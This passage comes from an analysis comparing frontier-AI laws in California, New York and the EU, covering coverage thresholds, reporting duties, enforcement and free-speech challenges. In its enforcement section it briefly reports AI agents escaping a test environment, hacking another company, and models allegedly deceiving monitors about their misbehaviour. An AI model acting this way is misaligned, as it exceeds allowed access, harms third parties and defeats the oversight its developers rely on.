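| Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | Large frontier developers | Company website, in the same report | Same deadline |
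| Summary of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Large frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services, confidentially | Within 15 days of discovery |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The private filings are exempt from California's public records law, though the state may share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government. Developers may redact the public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow,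 and keep the unredacted version for five years.

A separate provision bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or about how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The provision exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. On its face, the ban extends beyond the required documents to statements such as those a chief executive makes in an interview. It would apply to a company that invented a danger to make its model seem impressive as well as to one that hid a real danger.

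The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer must also report incidents and tell the truth about catastrophic risk, but the chapter sets no fine for failing to do so.

### Models A, B and C under the law

Models A and B both exceed the compute threshold, and their developer has enough revenue to count as a large frontier developer, so it has the same duties for both. It must apply its framework to each model, publish a transparency report when it deploys each one, and report any incidents.

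But the reports would differ. If the assessments worked properly, A's report would have to summarize a finding that the model can give expert-level help with a biological weapon, and describe the steps the developer took under its framework. B's report could state that testing found no such ability. The developer could still release A if it followed its own framework.

If the developer's revenue had been $450 million, it would have had to publish only the basic report for each model. That report would list the languages A supports, but the developer would not have to disclose what A can say about biological weapons. The revenue test determines whether the developer must publish anything about what a model can say, although the test itself does not refer to it.

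Training C took 8×10^24 operations, too few to meet the definition of a frontier model. C would meet it only if further training added more than 9.2×10^25 operations, over eleven times the original amount. If the developer trained C on A's outputs, the law doesn't expressly add A's training compute to C's total.

SB 53's whistleblower chapter, in the Labor Code, might still cover C because its definition of catastrophic risk applies to any foundation model, not just frontier models. If A's developer also built C, an employee responsible for safety incidents who reasonably believed C posed a specific and substantial danger could report it to the Attorney General, and the company could not lawfully retaliate.

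### How the bill moved away from capability

In July 2025 the bill was closer to a capability law. It defined a "dangerous capability" as a model's capacity to do any of four things, roughly the behaviors in the final law, and defined catastrophic risk as large-scale harm "involving a dangerous capability". Amendments the committee proposed that month would also have required a developer to tell the Attorney General the first time one of its models reached a dangerous-capability threshold the developer had set for itself, even if nothing had gone wrong.

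The September version merged "dangerous capability" into "catastrophic risk", and the enacted law omits the duty to report a newly reached threshold. The loss of that duty matters more than the change in wording, because although the final definition refers to a model "doing" something in a harmful incident instead of having the capacity to do it, a developer can't judge whether that incident is foreseeable without testing what the model can do.

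The committee wrote that amendments had narrowed the bill in several other ways to answer its opponents:

- The bill lost a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.
- The Attorney General lost the power to redefine covered developers by regulation.
- A covered developer's smaller foundation models dropped out of the bill. Under the July text, C would have been in scope if it had the same developer as A, unless the developer explained why it posed no material catastrophic risk.
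- Assessments of internal use became confidential filings instead of public documents.
- The revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million, and the maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.

Two groups that opposed the bill wanted coverage to depend more on capability. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, wanted a threshold based on "model capabilities, deployment context, and specific use cases". The Chamber of Commerce coalition said that the bill should focus on model risk rather than developer size, and it called a count of operations a flawed proxy that does not account for what a model can do. These are reasonable points about accuracy, but adopting them would have moved the law toward the kind of coverage trigger that is easiest to attack as a rule about information. The objections that the committee reprinted concern vagueness, security and cost,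 so the groups may not have been thinking about free speech.

### The findings a challenger would quote

Courts consider a law's findings as well as its rules, and in *Sorrell* Vermont's findings counted against it. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature wrote that the public would benefit from "increased awareness of" frontier AI capabilities. It saw a need to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms". It also found that some developers' voluntary reporting wasn't consistent or sufficient, and called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". A challenger would argue that California disliked what companies were telling the public and made them say something else.

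The comparison with Vermont is limited because California's legislature, in its findings, didn't accuse developers of persuading anyone of the wrong thing, as Vermont's accused drug companies of doing. California's findings also mention malfunctions and loss of control, dangers that can arise without any reader or listener.

The findings do less to justify the choice of 10^26. The July 8 bill said that this figure "captures the current frontier of foundation model development" and covers only developers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars. The enacted law omits that statement. It says that the aim is to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies, but also that models behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future. If a court applied strict scrutiny, a challenger would probably quote the point about future risks as evidence of a poor fit.

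### The annual review of definitions

By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". This requirement does not cover the definition of "catastrophic risk". The legislature would have to pass any change. It is unclear whether the department had finished its first report by mid-November 2026.

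The committee's September analysis says that the department may recommend criteria based on model capabilities. But the law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training whether it will be covered. Capability tests fit those preferences poorly. To avoid this problem, the department could keep compute as the initial filter and add a capability test for smaller models after training. That would bring C into the law, but coverage would then depend partly on what information a model can give people.

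### Enforcement so far

Only the Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalties, and no such suit appears to be public. The closest case is Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit against OpenAI, filed in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The caption of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53.

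Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous without proper safeguards and made deceptive promises about safety. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up its profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

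The deception claim overlaps with SB 53's ban on false statements, but Bonta led with older laws, probably in part because SB 53's ban covers only statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework, while the unfair competition law covers deceptive business practices in general. The remedies also differ. SB 53's enforcement section provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but has no provision for court-ordered changes or giving up profits.

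The attack may not have been a critical safety incident under SB 53. Accounts of it by the Associated Press and in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mention no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar losses, which leaves the deception clause. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models tried to deceive monitors about their misbehavior, but the state would also have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

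OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. These incidents would include conduct that could get past another company's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Such a duty would depend on what a model does to another company's computers. Newsom has since signed two bills meant to strengthen AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, which doesn't say whether either amends SB 53.

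## New York's RAISE Act before and after its amendment

The first version of New York's RAISE Act would have barred the release of some models because of the harm they could enable, which SB 53 never does. The amended version mostly copies SB 53. Comparing the two is useful because the same legislature addressed the same danger with quite different triggers.

RAISE stands for Responsible AI Safety and Education. The legislature passed the original bill, S6953-B, in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19. By then she and legislative leaders had agreed to rewrite it. According to the law firm Bond, Schoeneck & King (2025), Hochul often uses such "chapter amendments", in which she signs a bill instead of vetoing it, on condition that lawmakers revise it as she has asked. She signed the revision, S8828, on March 27, 2026.

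### Two routes into coverage

The first text is in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025). A model could count as a "frontier model" in either of two ways:

- Its training took more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost of more than $100 million.
- A developer made it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of that kind, at a compute cost of more than $5 million.

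"Compute cost" meant the price of the final training run at average US cloud rates on the day training started. Suppose a rented chip costs $2 an hour and performs 4×10^14 useful operations per second. Then:

compute cost ≈ operations ÷ (4×10^14 × 3,600) × $2

Models A and B would each cost about $417 million at 3×10^26 operations, and Model C would cost about $11 million at 8×10^24. A dollar threshold exempts more models as chips get cheaper. If the same chip rented for less than about 90 cents an hour, C would cost under $5 million and the law would no longer cover it, although it would be just as dangerous.

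The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Capability alone was therefore not enough to bring a model within the definition. A smaller model trained on a larger model's answers would qualify, but one that reached the same ability through better algorithms, without using the larger model, would not.

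The clause did not specify which capabilities to compare, or how close they had to be. A developer might distill A but leave out the dangerous part, the biology, and the bill gave no way to tell whether the resulting model would be "similar" if it matched A at everything else. On the other hand, the clause compared two models without naming any subject, unlike a test of whether a model can help make a nerve agent.

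Another company could also have distilled C from A. C would still have been a frontier model, but all the duties fell on "large developers", who had to have spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. A company whose only such model cost $11 million owed nothing. The clause mostly stopped a big laboratory from avoiding the law by releasing small copies of its own models. (Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says that a large developer also had to spend over $5 million on a single model. In S6953-B as signed, that figure appears only in the distillation clause.)

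The spending test covered some companies that a revenue test misses. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Ilya Sutskever's company, which is thought to do large training runs with no revenue.

### The ban on releasing a dangerous model

The first text defined "critical harm" as 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, that a large developer's use, storage or release of a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm had to result from either the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that, if a human did it, would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence.

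The casualty figure was higher than California's, but the rest of the definition was broader. It didn't require the model's help to be "expert-level" or the harm to come from a single incident, and it didn't exclude information that is already public.

A large developer could not deploy a frontier model if doing so "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". "Deploy" covered using the model within the company as well as releasing it to others, except for purposes such as research and testing. The attorney general could seek an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

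Transformer describes the ban as applying when a company's own tests find an unreasonable risk. The signed wording was broader, because a developer whose tests missed such a risk could also violate it. Reason Foundation's *New York's RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would have extraordinary discretion to decide which risks were unreasonable. That somewhat overstates the power, since the attorney general would have had to sue and a judge would have decided, though the bill didn't define "unreasonable" for the judge.

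To see how the ban would have worked, suppose the developer wants to release model A. A user would have to act on its instructions, and the bill had a special rule for harm inflicted by an "intervening human actor". The harm counted against the developer only if all of these were true:

- The developer's activities were a substantial factor in bringing the harm about.
- The user's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities.
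- A different design, security measures or safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or mitigated it.

The state could probably meet the first condition, since model A gives expert-level help. The second is harder, because almost none of A's users will try to make a weapon, and the developer would argue that an attack is possible but not probable. Model B would be good evidence for the state on the third, because it shows that the developer already knew how to build a model of the same size without the dangerous biology.

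If the state succeeded, the law would bar A from release and allow B. The two models have the same developer, compute and cost, so the law would treat them differently only because of what A can tell a user. If the same developer distilled C from A, C would also be barred. But the sentence that imposes the ban doesn't mention information or any topic, which matters to whether a court would call it a content-based restraint.

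If the developer added a safeguard to A, such as a filter that reliably blocked its answers about weapons, the remaining risk might be reasonable and the release lawful. Publishing A's weights for anyone to download would be harder to defend, because users could remove the filter.

### Eight days in March

The original version of the RAISE Act, S6953-B, was probably in force for eight days. It was to take effect on the ninetieth day after it became law, which was March 19, 2026, counting from December 19. AI Law Wiki reports that S8828, the amendment that would postpone that date, passed the Senate 58 to 1 on January 28 and the Assembly on March 11, but did not reach Hochul until March 20.

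She signed S8828 a week later, and a section that applied immediately moved the first text's effective date to January 1, 2027. By the wording of the two bills, the first text, including the ban, therefore bound developers from March 19 through March 26. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, also lists the act as entering into force on March 19. No state agency appears to have confirmed this, and nobody appears to have tried to enforce the law during that week.

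The rest of S8828, including the repeal of the old article, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither text imposes duties between March 27, 2026, and that date.

### What the second text changed

The New York State Senate (2026) replaced the whole article, and took most of the new definitions from SB 53 nearly word for word.

| | First text (S6953-B) | Second text (S8828) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Covered models | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Foundation models over 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning |
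| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers that spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm | "Critical harm": 100 or more casualties, or at least $1 billion | "Catastrophic risk": more than 50 casualties, or over $1 billion, in one incident |
| Information already public | No exclusion | Excluded |
| Releasing a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban, but large developers must follow their own frameworks |
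| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The amended act treats models A, B and C almost as California's law does. The developer has the same duties for A and B and may release either if it follows its own framework. C falls outside the law even if the developer distilled it from A. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, an analysis from around the time of the signing, predicted that the distillation clause would survive alongside the new revenue test, but the final text omits it.

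New York's law applies to C slightly less than California's does, because S8828 has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower chapter, which might protect an employee who reports that C is dangerous. The amendment also treats a company with no revenue more lightly, since it wouldn't need a framework even if it trained A.

The amendment also narrowed what developers must report. Under the first text, a "safety incident" included theft of a model's weights, a critical failure of the developer's controls, or a model acting on its own without a user's request. The event had to give demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, but nobody had to be hurt. If a thief copied A's weights, the first text would probably have required a report. The second text adopts California's list, which requires a report of such a theft only if it results in death or bodily injury.

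### What New York kept or added

The amended RAISE Act keeps the original 72-hour deadline for frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so it can't delay the deadline by waiting to finish its investigation.

The amended act also requires a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in New York. The statement lists the company's names, offices, contact people and major owners. For a private company, the major owners are everyone who holds a stake of 5 percent or more, or held one in the past five years. The developer must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the cost of administering the law. Failing to file can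 cost $1,000 a day.

The statement looks a bit like a license, since a company may not operate without one. But the bill sets no safety standard for accepting a statement and gives the state no express power to reject a complete one. None of the information the bill lists concerns what a model can do or say.

New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a research consortium. The act's first text had a similar exemption that was not limited to colleges in New York. AI Law Wiki notes that California has no academic exemption. New York's exemption makes the law partly speaker-based, because a university could train a copy of A for research without any of the duties a company would have. The distinction depends on who is doing the work and why, not on the model's answers, so it is weaker evidence of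 a content preference than Vermont's exceptions were in *Sorrell*.

### What the new office can change by rule

The largest difference from California is a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates banks and insurers. The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) can make rules, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that no California agency has comparable power under SB 53.

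Section 1429 of the new article lets the office adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed", but does not expressly let it change a definition. A rule lowering the compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would contradict the statute. The office is also supposed to recommend updates to the law in yearly reports starting in 2028, which suggests the legislature meant to make such changes itself.

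The office could still affect what a definition covers by interpreting it. S8828 copied SB 53's undefined phrase "publicly accessible". If the office ruled that paywalled papers qualify, some of A's answers might no longer count toward catastrophic risk. Officials would then be deciding which information is dangerous enough to matter, which the statute leaves mostly to developers.

Section 1429 also lets the office consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office might, for example, require every large developer to publish results on the same biology tests. The statute as written lets companies choose their own capability thresholds, so such a rule would give the state a much larger role in deciding what they must say. A developer could object to the rule on free-speech grounds even if it had no good objection to the statute.

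The office is still new and does not appear to have published any draft rules by late November 2026. In *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, Spangler (2026) reported in September that the governor had also raised the idea of requiring safeguards such as an AI "kill switch". Section 1429 mentions only reporting and publication as possible additions, so requiring such safeguards would probably take a new law.

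The department has issued filing guidance. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says that large frontier developers must register through an online portal by January 1, 2027, and submit summaries of risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter. The attorney general will enforce the act through a unit announced on November 17, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026).

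### Why New York rewrote the law

Hochul's main stated reason for the amendments was that the first text was unclear. In her signing memorandum, quoted by DWT, she objected to "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She also wanted to match California. Mondaq's analysis quotes the phrase "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* adds that the alignment may help large developers comply in several states at once.

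Bond, Schoeneck & King writes that technology companies also pushed their views aggressively, which led Governor Hochul to temper the legislature's approach. City & State New York (2025) reports that Hochul first proposed a complete rewrite, that legislators couldn't accept a bill weakened that much, and that their leaders won back some of what she wanted to remove.

Free speech is not among the reasons given in the part of the memorandum that DWT quotes or in S8828's findings. The changes also suggest that lawmakers had other concerns. They removed the deployment ban, the provision most exposed to a free-speech challenge, but they also removed the spending test and the duty to report stolen weights, neither of which depends on a model's output. The governor's complaint about specificity comes closest to a constitutional argument. Vagueness is a separate objection from content discrimination,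 though courts apply the vagueness doctrine more strictly when a law restricts speech.

S8828 added ten findings that challengers can quote, where S6953-B had none. Several are borrowed from California, including the criticism of developers' voluntary reporting.

Some legislators already want to go further with a bill known as RAISE Act 2.0, which would require independent audits and might limit the computing resources AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would also bring back a spending test. The bill would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*. That test would cover a company with huge training runs and no revenue, but not a small developer that had built model C cheaply.

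## The EU AI Act: designating models with systemic risk

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, could bring Model C under the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) by name because of how it performs on tests. Neither California nor New York gives its officials that power. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, the office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

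A model's capabilities can determine whether the Act covers it, but the coverage rules barely mention subject matter. Weapons and disinformation appear later, among the risks that a covered company must assess.

### The chain of definitions

Coverage depends on three terms in the European Commission's online text of *Article 3*.

A "general-purpose AI model" displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other products. A model that only plays chess, however well, is too narrow to qualify. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market.

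"High-impact capabilities" are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". The definition names no topic and sets no fixed level. The Commission expects the level to move as models improve, so a model could lose this status without changing. It's also unclear whether a model must match the most advanced models in every field or only in one, which would matter for a model that matched them in virology but was mediocre at everything else.

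"Systemic risk" is a risk that is specific to those high-impact capabilities and can spread widely through the products built on a model. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

This definition lists kinds of effects but no kinds of information, and it sets no minimum number of casualties. A wave of fake election news that injured nobody could qualify as a harm to society, though it would fall far short of catastrophic risk under the American laws.

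### Compute as evidence of capability

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, judged with technical tools such as benchmarks, or if the Commission decides that it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities, so ordinarily nobody has to run a benchmark. A company can dispute this presumption. The count is only evidence of capability under the Act, whereas in California a count of operations is part of the definition of a frontier model.

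The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the Act's articles, describes thresholds as tools that should strongly predict a model's generality, capabilities and associated risk. It also counts the computing power used for pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it applies these rules. They don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. The guidelines add a lower threshold for deciding whether a model is general-purpose. A model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission emphasized language because models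 that produce it can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. The test applies regardless of what the language is about, which might ease an American lawyer's concern about a rule based on whether a machine can produce words.

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it. Developers plan their computing power in advance, so the Commission tells them to estimate the total before the main training run starts. A developer planning a run of 3×10^26 operations would therefore send its notice before anyone could test the model. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how the developer reached it.

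Article 52 bases this duty on high-impact capabilities in general. In practice, until the Commission adopts a more detailed test, it treats compute as the only trigger, except for large modifications of models that already have high-impact capabilities.

The Commission also has a rule for companies that modify somebody else's model, a case that SB 53 leaves unclear. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. For Model A, the company would have to use over 10^26 operations for fine-tuning.

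### Disputing the presumption

A provider may argue in its notification that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

The most promising argument is that the model is far less capable than the leading models. Suppose a company's model was trained with 1.2×10^25 operations and scores well below the leading systems on benchmarks. The company has a reasonable case, because the Commission considers both how far a model exceeds the threshold and its measured or forecast results. The extra duties end when the Commission informs the company that it agrees. The company has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

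A provider can't avoid designation by pointing to its safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with high-impact capabilities still poses systemic risks even if it has a good filter, and the filter belongs in the company's plan for managing those risks. The guidelines are less clear about a model that never acquired a dangerous ability. In them, the Commission invites providers to describe how they selected their training data when arguing about capability, but it doesn't say whether leaving out biology papers counts as a mitigation.

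### Designation and the Annex XIII criteria

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and had met once by August 2026, The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports. Annex XIII of the Act lists what the Commission must take into account:

| Group | Criteria |
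| --- | --- |
| Training inputs | Number of parameters; quality or size of the data set; training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy use |
| Capabilities | Types of input and output, "e.g. biological sequences", with state-of-the-art thresholds for each type; benchmarks and evaluations, including the number of tasks the model can do without more training, its ability to learn new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use |
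| Market reach | Impact on the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users in the EU; number of registered end-users |

The annex doesn't assign weights to the criteria or set an overall threshold for designation. Even reaching 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about a model's impact on the market, so the Commission would still have to conclude that the model's capabilities or impact matched those of the most advanced models.

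A designated provider can ask for a reassessment after six months, but it must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again.

The Commission can also amend the annex, change the 10^25 threshold or add benchmarks by adopting a delegated act, a rule made under powers the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each have three months to object, and either can extend that period by three months. The Commission could therefore add a specific biology test to the coverage rules without new legislation, whereas California's technology department can only recommend a new definition to the legislature.

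The threshold was still 10^25 in the Act's text as of July 27, 2026, and no later change appears to be public. That text includes the amendments from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems but did not change Articles 51 to 55. The European Commission has said it might adjust the threshold or add others so that the rule continues to single out the most advanced models.

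No designation under Annex XIII, and no dispute over a notification, appears to be public as of early December 2026. The AI Office has begun requesting information from companies, however, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of formal requests. One covered safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and went to companies including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. As Mondaq describes them, neither set concerned whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class.

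### Where weapons and manipulation come in

Once the Act covers a model, Article 55 requires its provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The provider must then consider particular subjects.

Recital 110's examples of those risks include major accidents, lower barriers to making chemical or biological weapons, offensive cyber capabilities and models that copy themselves. They also include negative effects on democratic processes and "the dissemination of illegal, false, or discriminatory content", a risk defined entirely by the content of speech.

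The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, turns the general idea into a working list. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess four risks for every covered model:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of human control over a model;
- large-scale cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

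Harmful manipulation means using persuasion, deception or personalized targeting to distort the beliefs or behavior of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. The Code therefore covers a model that is unusually good at changing voters' minds. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act contains anything similar.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. They set capability levels, called tiers, for judging whether a risk is acceptable, and agree to go ahead with a model only if its risks are acceptable. In the terms used for the American laws, the tiers are a duty trigger, and they can keep a model off the market, as the ban in the first RAISE Act would have done. But the company sets the tiers itself, as under SB 53, and joining the Code is voluntary. Meta declined to sign when the Code was launched, and Elon Musk's xAI signed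 only the safety chapter. A company that doesn't sign must satisfy the Commission by other means.

### Models A, B and C under the Act

The Act would presume that Models A and B both have high-impact capabilities, because each took 30 times the threshold amount of compute. The developer's $600 million in revenue doesn't matter, nor does whether it charges for the models. But the Act covers the models only if the developer places them on the EU market, which can include using a model internally for processes essential to a service it sells there.

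B's lack of biology knowledge probably wouldn't exempt it from designation. If B otherwise performs like A, it still matches the most advanced models at most tasks. Even if the Commission accepted that B couldn't help with a biological weapon, the developer would also have to address the risks of cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. The difference between A and B would appear in their risk assessments, as it does under SB 53.

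C, at 8×10^24 operations, is just below the threshold. Since C is as capable as A, it may already meet the capability test in Article 51, but without a presumption the developer could easily disagree. The Commission could settle the matter by designating C, relying on benchmark results that show it equals A. The extra duties would begin when the Commission informed the developer. Before that, the developer would still owe the basic duties that apply to every general-purpose model on the EU market, such as having a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. California's and New York's frontier laws would not require these documents.

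Distillation could bring C in even without a designation, because the EU counts the cost of generating synthetic data. A has a trillion parameters, and producing one token takes about two operations per parameter:

compute to generate data ≈ 2 × 10^12 parameters × 10^12 tokens = 2×10^24

A trillion tokens of A's answers would therefore raise C's total from 8×10^24 to 10^25, and any more would trigger the presumption. C trained on about 13 trillion tokens, so slightly more than one token in thirteen would have to come from A to trigger it. Counting the same compute under SB 53 would make no difference, since C would remain far below the 10^26 threshold.

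### How EU courts would review a designation

The developer of C could ask the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts, to annul the designation. It could cite freedom of expression and information (Article 11) and freedom to conduct a business (Article 16) under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. Article 52 of the Charter permits limits on both. Any limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate, meaning it must serve a genuine public interest and go no further than necessary.

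EU judges can consider the content at stake when they weigh how serious an interference with expression is, but they don't choose a test by first classifying the law as content-based or content-neutral. In *Philip Morris Brands* (2016), the Court of Justice upheld limits on cigarette labels that apply even to accurate statements, because health mattered more. Justice Kennedy was much less willing in *Sorrell* to let a state keep truthful information from people for their own good.

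The Digital Omnibus shows how freely European legislators can base rules on content. From December 2, 2026, it bans AI systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also bans systems that will foreseeably and reproducibly generate such images, if the provider lacks adequate safeguards. This capability trigger depends on what an image shows. An American court would start by treating the distinction between consensual and non-consensual intimate images of adults as content-based, though child sexual abuse material generally has no First Amendment protection.

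Cases about other EU technology laws suggest that a challenge to the AI Act's coverage rules would be difficult. The Digital Markets Act, like the AI Act, presumes that companies above certain figures belong in a regulated class and lets them argue otherwise. In 2024 the General Court rejected an attempt by ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to rebut that presumption. In 2025 the same court rejected Amazon's claim that its designation as a very large online platform, a status that depends mainly on user numbers, violated its Charter rights, including freedom of expression. No EU court appears to have decided whether a model's answers count as its developer's expression.

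### A thought experiment: Annex XIII as a state law

No US state has copied Annex XIII word for word, let a state agency designate models under it, and given the developers of those models duties like those in SB 53. If one did, the answers to the three questions drawn from *Sorrell* would be mixed.

The text looks fairly safe from a claim that it targets particular subject matter, because parameters, data and energy have no topic. A challenger would quote "biological sequences" (strings of letters that represent DNA or proteins) as proof that the state had singled out biology. The state could reply that the phrase is an example of a data type, like text or images, and that it covers the genome of baker's yeast as well as that of a virus.

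The benchmark criterion is the more serious problem, because the agency chooses the benchmarks. If it designated C based on broad tests of reasoning and coding, the order would have little to do with any particular subject. But if it relied on C's answers to virology questions, it would have trouble defending the order without discussing what C tells people, and the developer would have a much better case against that order than against the whole statute. In a facial challenge, the state could cite the Ninth Circuit's ruling on California's children's design code, because most of the annex's criteria don't depend on content either. The ruling would be of limited help, though, because any one of the code's indicators was enough for coverage, while Annex XIII has the agency consider all its criteria together.

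That freedom creates a separate free-speech problem in the United States. In *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down parts of an ordinance on newspaper racks because it gave the mayor almost unlimited discretion to refuse permits. Annex XIII sets standards for designation but doesn't say how to weigh them. The state would answer that designation doesn't stop anyone from speaking. That argument is good if the duties are mostly reports, but poor if a designated model needs approval before release.

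The criteria on market reach are relevant to whether the law singles out speakers. In *Grosjean v. American Press Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana tax on advertising in newspapers that sold more than 20,000 copies a week. The tax applied to 13 papers, nearly all of which opposed Senator Huey Long. A challenger would compare a model's registered users to a newspaper's circulation. The state would say that a faulty model with 50 million users can hurt more people than one with 5,000. It could also cite *TikTok*, where the number of Americans exposed helped justify special treatment. Much would depend on whether officials seemed to be designating companies they disliked.

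Annex XIII contains no findings about what hearers might do with information, so the third question depends on what else the state copies. Copying Recital 110 would greatly help a challenger, because the recital's concern about "false" content conflicts with the American rule that a statement doesn't lose protection merely because it is untrue. If the legislature also borrowed the Code's description of harmful manipulation, it would record a fear of persuasion, as Vermont did when it complained about drug companies' influence on doctors. The state could argue that it meant covert deception, but the Code's wording also covers persuasion. A legislature that copied the annex and gave cyberattacks and loss of control as its reasons would leave a challenger much less to quote.

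## xAI v. Bonta and duties to publish

A company could challenge the publication duties in SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act as compelled speech even if a model's answers aren't speech. Nobody appears to have done so yet, but xAI has sued over an older and simpler California disclosure law, AB 2013. Its case, *X.AI LLC v. Bonta*, is before the Ninth Circuit, which would also hear an appeal about SB 53.

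### What AB 2013 requires

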